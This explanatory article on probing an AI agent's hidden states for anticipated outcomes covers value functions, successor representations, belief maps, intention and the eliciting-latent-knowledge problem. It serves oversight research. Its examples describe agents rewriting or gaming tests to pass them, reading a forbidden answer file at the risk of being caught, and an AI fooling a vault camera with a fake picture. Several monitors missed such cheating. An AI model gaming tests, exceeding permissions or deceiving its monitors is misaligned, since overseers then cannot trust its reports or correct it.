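# Reading an agent's anticipated outcomes from its hidden states

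## Anticipated outcomes, hidden states and probes

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to complete a task. Most agents in current research are language models with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. A system that chooses among actions may internally estimate what each action will lead to. This estimate is its anticipated outcome, which may differ from the actual outcome. Researchers try to read such estimates from the numbers inside the network, hoping that an overseer could learn that a plan will fail or cause harm before the agent carries it out.

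A user might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test, which is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the answer. The agent can correct the bug, or it can edit the test so that the wrong answer counts as right. The test passes either way. Before the agent makes the edit, an overseer (a person or a second program that can interrupt it) would like to know whether the agent expects each option to make the test pass, break something else, or be noticed.

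Agents sometimes tamper with the tests they are given. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version built on SWE-bench, a collection of real repair jobs from open-source projects. Some models rewrote the tests, while others wrote objects that compare equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different answers to the same input. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems, but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The cheating they missed is one reason to examine the agent's hidden states too.

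### Runs, rewards and values

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The terms for describing a run come from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent as following a policy, a rule that picks an action from its current state. The environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent did. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

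A coding agent's reward often depends on whether the tests pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that this check can verify that a patch passes, but not that the agent produced it legitimately. An agent that modifies the tests, or the program that runs them, can get the same reward as one that fixes the bug.

The value of a state is the total future reward that an agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

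V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E means the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. An action has a value too: the same sum, given that the agent takes that action first.

Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 when the test passes and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If tampering takes two steps, its value is 0.9. An honest repair that takes twenty steps is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. Without discounting, both are worth 1. Value describes an outcome poorly because it measures how much reward lies ahead, not what the world will look like when the reward arrives. A repaired program and a gutted test can therefore have the same value. A successor representation, a table of how often the agent expects to visit each future state, distinguishes the two outcomes.

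### Where to look

Language-model agents seldom come with a table of either sort that an overseer could open. What they do have is hidden states. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a vector of numbers, and that vector is the hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the hidden state is usually the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer ℓ as

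h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part mostly moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms it at each position separately. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so anything an early layer computes and a later layer uses should appear there.

Recording an agent's hidden states produces a lot of data. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied two open models whose hidden states contain 2,048 numbers each. The median run was 36,000 tokens long. The researchers kept the hidden states of only every fifth token, but their 22,714 runs still yielded 22.4 million vectors.

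The search for concepts in hidden states relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If it does, how far a hidden state extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which models encode information in curved or tangled ways.

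### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The readout is the score for a particular hidden state. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring the scores as close as possible to a set of labels, while the language model stays fixed.

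The labels come from recorded outcomes. Each time an agent edited the code, Silva and colleagues saved that version of the program and checked whether it parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any test that used to pass now failed. The last is a side effect, a change that was not part of the task. Every hidden state between one edit and the next got the labels of the earlier edit. To make a probe predict later outcomes instead of current ones, they paired the same hidden state with the label from some number of steps later. To distinguish repair from tampering, an overseer also has to label each run using a copy of the tests that the agent could not change.

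A probe can score well without detecting a real link between hidden states and outcomes, so experimenters need controls. Silva and colleagues made up to ten runs of each task. If runs of one task had appeared in both the training set and the test set, a probe could have memorised the task and its usual result, so they divided the data by task. They also retrained every probe on shuffled labels, which removes any real link between hidden state and outcome. A probe that still does well after that is fitting noise, but theirs did no better than guessing. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, added a check that replaced the hidden states with random noise, and another that gave the probe the answer to make sure it could succeed when it should. They also compared their probes with a baseline that used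 only the length of the run so far.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The best probe that Silva and colleagues trained to predict whether the program passes its tests also reached 0.83.

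AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that a readout of 0.9 goes with a 90% risk of failure. It is also a poor guide to how an alarm will perform at a strict threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm. Their preferred design averaged above 0.95 AUROC on development data. On the test data, with the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe flagged 43% of the dangerous ones.

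### What happens, what the agent expects, what it intends

A probe trained on recorded outcomes learns to forecast what will happen, which may differ from what the agent expects. For example, the coding agent may write a patch that misses an edge case and believe the patch is correct. Besides the agent's opinion of the patch, its hidden state carries information such as which library it is working on, how many attempts have already failed, and how long the run has gone on. From this information, a probe could learn that late patches to this sort of code tend to fail, and give a high failure score while the agent expects success. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between what a probe can compute from a representation and what the model encodes in it.

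To tell whether a probe tracks the agent's expectation or the actual outcome, we need runs where the agent expects the wrong outcome, because the two are the same whenever the agent is right.

Philosophers face a related problem in deciding when an internal state counts as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that work relying on only one of these has had problems. A high AUROC is evidence that a probe meets the accuracy condition, but it doesn't test the other three.

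Intention is a further step. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define it through the reasons for a choice. An agent intends to cause an outcome o by its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about o as well. Leaving out refinements, the condition is

E[utility of the chosen action] ≤ E[utility of another action, with o guaranteed].

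An agent acts for the sake of an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act once it was given that outcome anyway. The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes that meets this condition, which excludes side effects such as the newsletter a donor receives after giving to charity.

A faithful readout of anticipated outcomes can include outcomes the agent does not intend, as their surgeon robot example shows. The robot can operate on a patient with a brain tumour who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. It operates, and the patient dies. The robot could foresee that death was likely, but it did not intend it, because a guarantee that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery any more attractive. It did intend survival, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient were certain to live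 without surgery. A readout taken as the operation began would have shown a high chance of death, and an overseer who mistook that for an intention to kill would have stopped the only available treatment.

The coding agent that edits a test intends the test to pass, because it would not have made the edit if the test were certain to pass anyway. It also intends the edit's effect on the test as a means to that end, just as a robot that sets out to fetch coffee intends, on this definition, to acquire the beans. The agent may also foresee that the bug will stay in the program, but this need not be any part of its reason for the edit. Ward and colleagues give the parallel example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. The user has good reason to care about the bug even if the agent didn't intend it, as Alice does about her car. A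 readout of anticipation includes both intended and merely foreseen results, and does not distinguish between them.

To tell which anticipated outcomes an agent intends, Ward and colleagues suggest fixing an outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent changes its action. This test can give the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, and so changed more than the one outcome it was supposed to fix.

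### Four tests for a readout

We have good reason to think a readout shows what an agent anticipates if the readout can be decoded from the hidden states, is specific to the current run, is connected to the agent's actions, and responds to the agent's beliefs about consequences.

The controls above establish decodability, a weak requirement that most published probes meet. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that reads a single hidden state, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. Across 444 programming tasks, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the first attempt would pass, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone.

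That result also shows why the readout must be specific to the run. If the same model receives the same prompt ten times, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same each time, and so is the probe's score. If the agent then repairs the program in six runs and tampers with the test in four, a probe at that position cannot tell those runs apart, however well it ranks tasks. A high AUROC over runs of many different tasks may therefore reflect little more than which tasks are hard.

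Whether behaviour depends on the readout takes an intervention. Silva and colleagues state the limit of their own evidence in four words: "Decodability is not causality." One method, amnesic probing, deletes whatever lies along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model carry on from h′. If the direction held the agent's expectation that a doctored test will pass, and that expectation was moving it to doctor the test, then deleting it should make tampering rarer. Activation patching goes the other way: it copies the component along w from one run into another, and the experimenter watches whether the choice follows. Barez and colleagues warn that a null result from deletion proves little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and that deletion can damage other concepts on the way.

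An overseer who only wants an alarm arguably doesn't need to know whether the model uses the direction that a probe reads. Barez and colleagues' survey describes probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. A direction computed from a few pairs of prompts, which need not be related to the trigger or the misbehaviour, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. This did not require showing that the model used the direction. The survey accordingly counts early detection and triage as proper uses of probes, but considers it improper to judge a model's safety from probe results. A correlation is enough for an alarm as long as it holds where the alarm is used. Calling the readout the agent's expectation is a stronger claim, which requires an intervention to test whether the model uses the direction.

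The last test changes only the agent's belief about consequences. In one of their settings, Zhong and colleagues restored any altered test before scoring, so editing it gained nothing. An experimenter could run that setting twice and tell the agent about the restoration in only one condition. Tampering would fail in both, but a readout of the agent's expectation should predict failure only when the agent knows about the restoration. A readout that tracks real outcomes should not differ between the conditions. Ward and colleagues illustrate the dependence on belief with an old philosophical case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, an outcome he wanted but did not expect his driving to cause.

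### What a warning is good for

Agent runs often fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks, and a run may use much of its budget before anyone learns how it ended. With an early warning, an overseer could stop the run, call in a person, or have the agent try another approach, but these responses require a warning about that particular run. A score that only marks the task as hard can still help in deciding how to allocate computing time, which model to use, or whether to attempt the task at all.

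Stopping the agent is the riskiest response. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor predicted failure well on recorded runs but lowered the success rate when it could interrupt live ones, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded. Asking a human is less disruptive. When Zhong and colleagues let agents quit and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This option depends on the agent to flag the problem, but a readout of its hidden states could prompt the same question when it doesn't.

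Probes are best suited to deciding what to inspect, since a false alarm then leads only to a second look. The agent already produces the hidden states as it works, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor. They had the probe score every conversation and sent only the uncertain ones to the monitor, which worked better than either method alone for the same amount of compute. For the coding agent, inspection can simply mean holding back the edit and running an untouched copy of the tests. This exposes a doctored test even when the readout is unreliable, but it would miss a program written to recognise the test and return the expected answer.

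## 1993 to 2020: successor representations and maps of expected states

The successor representation began as an aid to learning. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them, and showed how an agent could learn a table that captures this similarity. The table is also a forecast of where the agent will go next. In 2020, three researchers built a closely related representation to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

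### Value and action value

The value of an action, usually written Q, is the same discounted sum as the value V(s) of a state, but with the first move fixed:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the agent starts in s and takes a],

where the agent follows its policy after the first move. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by those probabilities.

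Everything after the first reward in this sum is itself a value, discounted by one step. So Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn from every step without waiting for the run to end. The agent compares the value it had predicted with the value implied by what happened next. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

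The agent then adds a fraction α of this error to V(s). Q-learning, which Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, call the best-known algorithm for learning the values of the best policy, does the same for actions. Its update assumes that the agent will take the best action available in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

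### The successor representation

Dayan's table has a row for each state the agent might be in now and a column for each state it might visit. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[1(s₀ = s′) + γ1(s₁ = s′) + γ²1(s₂ = s′) + … | s₀ = s].

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain to visit s′ exactly once, three steps from now, the entry is γ³.

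Values follow from this table in one step. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that the agent gets R(s′) whenever it is in s′. The value of s is then the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ) over all future times t. Grouping the terms of that sum by state instead of by time gives

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′),

or V = M·R for the whole table. As Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, point out, this splits a value into information about future states and the reward in each state. If the rewards change while the policy stays the same, the agent only has to relearn R.

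An agent can learn M by the same method as V. After a step from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state j:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)].

This is the TD update for value, with the reward replaced by 1 when the agent is in state j and 0 otherwise. In effect, the agent learns a separate value function for each state.

The entries depend on the agent's policy. In a maze example from Murphy's overview, the entry for one pair of states is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it follows the best policy, whose route to the goal runs through the second state. This dependence is useful to an overseer, who wants to know what will happen given how this agent behaves.

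M is defined as an average over what would really happen, but the table an agent learns is an estimate from its own experience and can be wrong. Only the learned table could represent the outcomes the agent anticipates.

### Two actions with the same value

Suppose that a coding agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take one of two actions, each of which ends the run at the next state. The safe action is a modest patch that leads to a partial fix, worth 0.5. The risky action is to open a file of answers that the agent has no permission to read. Half the time this leads to a full fix, worth 1, and half the time a monitor catches the agent, which is worth 0. The action values are

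Q(start, safe) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Q(start, risky) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45.

An overseer who could read these values perfectly would see no difference between the actions. A successor representation with a row for each action does distinguish them:

| | Partial fix | Full fix | Caught | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in this state | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | |
| Expected visits, safe action | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
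| Expected visits, risky action | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Some authors, including Murphy, start counting visits at the next state instead of the current one. Both values would then be 0.5, and the risk of being caught would appear as 0.5 instead of 0.45.

The two tables also differ in what they retain from a single experience. Suppose the agent has not yet tried the risky action, so the action's value and expected visits are still 0, and the monitor catches the agent on the first try. The agent expected no reward and got none, so the TD error for value is 0 and the value stays at 0. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the entry for being caught rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, assuming the agent has already learned that the caught state counts as one visit to itself.

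Breaking the value down by time would not help here. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) trained agents to predict each of their next rewards separately. In their example, a drone can fly towards one treasure chest worth 4 or towards four coins worth 1 each. The two Q-values, 3.26 and 3.52, are close, but the separate predictions show one late reward on one route and several early ones on the other. For the coding agent, the predictions are the same for both actions, with nothing now and 0.45 at the next step. A forecast of the whole distribution of total reward would show that the risky action is a gamble, but it would not distinguish being caught from a harmless crash, because both are worth 0.

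Most tasks have too many states for a table. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues therefore replaced visits to states with features of what happens, such as whether a test breaks. Successor features are the expected discounted sums of these features. Multiplying each sum by its feature's weight and adding the results gives Q.

The same forecast can also predict costs. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) gave their agent one set of weights for rewards and another for costs. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward minus λ times its expected cost, and λ increases after any run that exceeds a cost budget. If being caught has a cost of 1, the risky action above has an expected cost of 0.45 and the safe one has none, so any positive λ breaks the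 tie. In a simulated maze where certain cells cost 1 per step, the agent adapted within a few interactions when the researchers changed the costs, because it could keep its forecast and relearn only the weights.

### Recovering expected states from values

Most agents that learn by Q-learning have no successor representation. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) asked whether an observer could afterwards use the Q-values alone to work out which states such an agent had expected. They stated as a theorem that this is impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy.

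Their proof is an example with two routes. The agent starts at s₀ and can go up to s₁ or down to s₂, with no reward for either move. From s₁, going up again earns 2 and going down earns 1. From s₂, going down again earns 2 and going up earns 1. Without discounting, the best total on either route is 2, so both actions at s₀ have a value of 2, and so does s₀ itself. An observer who sees only that the agent values s₀ at 2 cannot tell whether it expects to pass through s₁ or s₂.

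The example proves less than the theorem states. In the NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), written for the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery sometimes fails. Later work identified cases in which it succeeds. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranged the Bellman equation for environments without chance:

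V(next state) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ.

An observer who knows the reward and the discount factor can use this equation to identify the next state, provided no two states have the same value. The method tolerates small errors in the values. It fails in Yau and colleagues' example because s₁ and s₂ both have a value of 2.

Chance causes a worse problem than ties. In the coding example, the three outcomes have different values, so Adamczyk's condition on ties holds. For the risky action, the formula gives 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, the value of the partial fix. An observer who forgot that the action was a gamble would conclude that the agent was certain of a partial fix, the one outcome the risky action cannot produce.

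Values for more than one goal can resolve this. Suppose the coding agent had also learned values for a second goal that pays 1 for being caught and nothing otherwise. The risky action would have a value of 0.45 for this goal, so the chance of being caught must be 0.5. The rest of the first goal's value must come from the remaining probability of 0.5, and only a full fix is worth enough to supply it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) generalised this argument. It showed that one generic goal is enough to determine where every action leads in a finite, deterministic environment. If actions can have random outcomes, the paper's guarantee requires enough goals to span the whole set of states.

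Letcher and colleagues also built a method that does this in practice. It starts with a guess about where each action leads and adjusts it until the Bellman equation reproduces the agent's values. They recovered the layout of a four-room maze almost perfectly from the values of one goal. They needed the values of four goals for a windy version of the maze and 20 for a version with teleporting. They describe the recovered model as one possible "subjective belief" of the agent. If the agent's values are wrong, the model can be wrong in a corresponding way, which is what someone trying to read the agent's anticipated outcomes would want.

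### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' own solution was to collect the missing information during training. Alongside its Q-table, their agent keeps a belief map H. For each state s and action a, H(s, a) is a table of the states and actions that the agent expects to follow, again with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates Q(s, a), it also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)].

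Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update closely resembles the one for Dayan's table, except that H is trained on the same experiences as Q, in the same order, with the same step size and the same assumed next action.

Because of this, the map H and the values Q agree throughout training. Yau and colleagues proved by induction that H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) after every update. Here R is a table of the reward for each state and action, and the dot means multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the results.

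1. Before training, every entry of H and Q is 0, so both sides are 0.
2. Suppose that the two sides agree for every state and action before some update. Multiplying the updated map by R gives

   H_new(s, a)·R = (1 − α) H_old(s, a)·R + α[1(s, a)·R + γH_old(s′, a*)·R].

3. By assumption, each H_old·R on the right equals the matching Q_old, and 1(s, a)·R is just the reward r. The right-hand side is therefore

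   (1 − α) Q_old(s, a) + α[r + γQ_old(s′, a*)],

   which is the Q-learning update. So H_new(s, a)·R = Q_new(s, a), and the two sides still agree.

The proof assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the state and action. Yau and colleagues gave similar proofs for Monte Carlo control, which learns from whole runs, and double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and therefore needs two maps.

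A map can agree with Q and still be wrong. In the coding example, a map that sends the risky action to a partial fix would also multiply out to 0.45. The argument for H is that it records the same experiences that produced the values, so a gap or bias in those experiences affects both.

H also has no influence on what the agent does, because the agent chooses actions by looking up Q. One NeurIPS referee asked whether anyone could use the maps to alter an agent's behaviour, since that would be evidence that they capture what drives it. This is impossible for a Q-table agent, which never consults the map when choosing. H only describes the expectations implicit in the agent's training.

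Yau and colleagues call the contents of the map "intended outcomes". This term is too strong under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, because the map for the risky action includes being caught, and the agent does not take the action in order to be caught.

### Deep networks

Tables that cover every state and action quickly become very large. The taxi game that Yau and colleagues used has 500 states and 6 actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries and its full belief map has 9 million. For larger problems, researchers replace the Q-table with a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN). Yau and colleagues trained a second network to predict H, using the first network's Q-values to choose the next action.

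The guarantee fails in this setting. Both networks start from random weights, so H·R and Q differ from the start and the induction has no base case. The inductive step fails too. A table update changes one entry by an exact amount, but a training step changes a network's predictions for many states at once, and the changes differ between networks. Yau and colleagues still expected a well-configured map network to converge to a good approximation, but they warned that with deep networks the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and that someone might then take harmful action to correct it.

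### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

The experiments used three standard test environments. One was a simplified blackjack in which the agent could only hit (take another card) or stick, and it trained for 500,000 hands. The reward for sticking depends on the dealer's cards, so the researchers added four final states (bust, won, drew and lost) to make the reward a fixed function of the state. When the agent held 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for hitting showed that it expected to keep hitting until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20, which is unsurprising because every face card counts as 10.

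A second blackjack agent was trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experiences. In one hand it held 7 against a dealer's 5, so no single card could take it past 21. Its belief map for hitting put more weight on eventually going bust than the well-trained agent's map did, and this led it to stick too early. The belief map helps explain this behaviour because it preserves what the training data led the agent to expect, including mistaken expectations. Forward simulation, in which an observer lets the agent play on many times and counts the states it reaches, instead estimates what does happen.

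This is the best evidence in the paper that a belief map adds something, and the referees wanted more of it. One noted that simulation is easy and that the map is worth having only if agents' expectations differ from what happens. The referee wrote that the blackjack case showed someone could construct such an agent, but not that the problem arises in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review also called this mismatch a major assumption that the paper should have stated at the start and tested.

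In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the four continuous measurements of cart and pole into 162 cells, so the agent saw its situation only roughly. A simulation from one exact starting point followed the same path every time, but the belief map spread over many possible states. The researchers attributed the spread to the agent's coarse view, since small differences it cannot see lead to very different paths. They also multiplied the maps by the rewards and recovered the Q-table up to rounding error, which confirmed the proof numerically.

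The taxi agent has to find a passenger, pick them up and drive them to a destination. Early in a run, its map showed several possible routes on top of each other, including the outward journey and the return. As the run went on, these narrowed to the shortest path.

Yau and colleagues compared two actions by subtracting one action's map from the other's. In one taxi state, the best and second-best actions led along different but equally good routes, so the tie in their theorem also occurred in an agent they had trained. For the coding agent, subtracting the safe map from the risky one gives +0.45 for a full fix, +0.45 for being caught and −0.9 for a partial fix. When each difference is multiplied by its reward, the results add up to 0, even though the two actions have no outcome in common.

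The taxi agent with a deep network gave fuzzier maps that showed a similar pattern. But these environments are all small, and Yau and colleagues acknowledged that their method works best where a table would suffice. Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown this kind of decomposition to scale to complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggested learning the map over human concepts instead of raw states, so that a chess program could explain a move as leading to a pinned knight.

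### What the theorem leaves open

Yau and colleagues' theorem is about Q-values, which are an agent's outputs. They said explicitly that they were not trying to understand the internal computations that produce those values. A network's hidden states may contain much more information than its output. Girstl and colleagues designed their agent this way. One part of the network computes successor features, and a final step multiplies them by the reward weights to give Q. An observer can therefore read the forecast itself from the layer before Q, without the ambiguity that the theorem identifies in Q alone.

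Another network could produce the same Q-values without such a layer, for instance by memorising a value for each state and action. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a successful probe, but it gives no reason to expect one. Researchers have to examine a particular network's hidden states to find out whether it forecasts future states.

There is a separate argument that capable agents must contain information about consequences in some form. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of up to n steps in sequence. Their algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its choice which one it is better placed to achieve. After enough such choices, the algorithm can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error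 of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 yields an estimate within about 0.11 of the truth. For an agent that plans only one step ahead, they proved that no method can extract anything useful from its choices. The original proof assumes an agent that sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though randomised agents give less accurate estimates.

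These results suggest that a competent agent's network has to encode a good deal about what its actions lead to. They do not show which layers hold that information, and they concern the agent's choices across many goals rather than what it expects from the action it is considering. Researchers have since reported features resembling successor representations in Llama, a family of open language models, and have trained probes to read value from language models' hidden states. Even a perfect value probe would return 0.45 for both of the coding agent's actions, so an overseer worried about the risky one would need a probe for the states that action leads to.

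## 2021: reading predictions that no observer can check

To train a probe for the states an action leads to, someone has to label those states, and sometimes nobody can. For example, if an agent fools the sensors its overseer relies on, the record of the run looks like a success. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its overseers cannot observe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in a report of the same name for the Alignment Research Center.

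### The vault and the diamond

Their example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and so many moving parts that an AI has to operate them. The AI chooses its actions as follows.

1. A network called the predictor takes in what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries them out.
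2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and picks one whose predicted video looks good.

People can follow a simple sequence of actions but not a complicated one. The search may find a complicated sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera. The predicted video still shows a diamond, so people approve the plan.

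To predict what the camera would show, the predictor must have represented the fake picture in some form. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" would therefore be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work if the AI became much more capable than the people installing the cameras.

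### Two reporters with the same score

The first attempt was to give the predictor an extra output, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. For a single yes-or-no question, the simplest reporter would be a probe. People would train the reporter on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and they can tell what happened, hoping it would also answer honestly in harder cases.

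To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location. The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

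| What the predictor expects | Camera shows a diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| The thief takes it in plain view | No | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief takes it behind a fake picture | Yes | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, where both reporters are always right. If the labellers are sometimes fooled, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

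Suppose a linear probe reads a hidden state made of two numbers. The first is 1 if the network predicts that the diamond will stay and −1 if not. The second is 3 if the network predicts that the camera will show a diamond and −3 if not, because the network happens to represent the picture more strongly. In training the two predictions always agree, so every hidden state is (1, 3) or (−1, −3). A probe with weights (3, 0) uses only the real outcome and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the picture, but they give identical scores on all the training data, so no amount of such data can separate them.

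The choice then depends on the training method. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights can only add multiples of the hidden states it trains on, so it ends with weights k(1, 3) for some positive k. With equal numbers of both labels, the constant b stays at 0. The score is σ(10k) for a diamond that is really there and σ(8k) for a fake picture, whose hidden state is (−1, 3). With k = 0.5, these scores are 0.99 and 0.98. If the network had represented the real outcome more strongly, with the 3 and the 1 swapped, the fake would have scored 0.02.

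### Labels from someone who knows the trick

One remedy Christiano and colleagues considered was to get labels from a person who knows more than the observer. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that all is well. Training should then favour the direct translator, which gets the label right, over a reporter that imitates this observer and gets it wrong.

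The counterexample is a reporter that works as a better human simulator. The observer could have understood the operator's trick after an explanation, so the reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would fit the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would fail only when the AI used something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory, and no operator could have put such a case in the training data.

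Developers who plant known examples of test tampering in a coding agent's training data face the same problem. Their probe may learn to read what the agent expects, or to recognise the tricks the developers thought of.

Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising reporters that are complex, slow or inconsistent, and described a way each penalty could fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a later proposal that uses two worlds with the same camera view, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what happened to the diamond.

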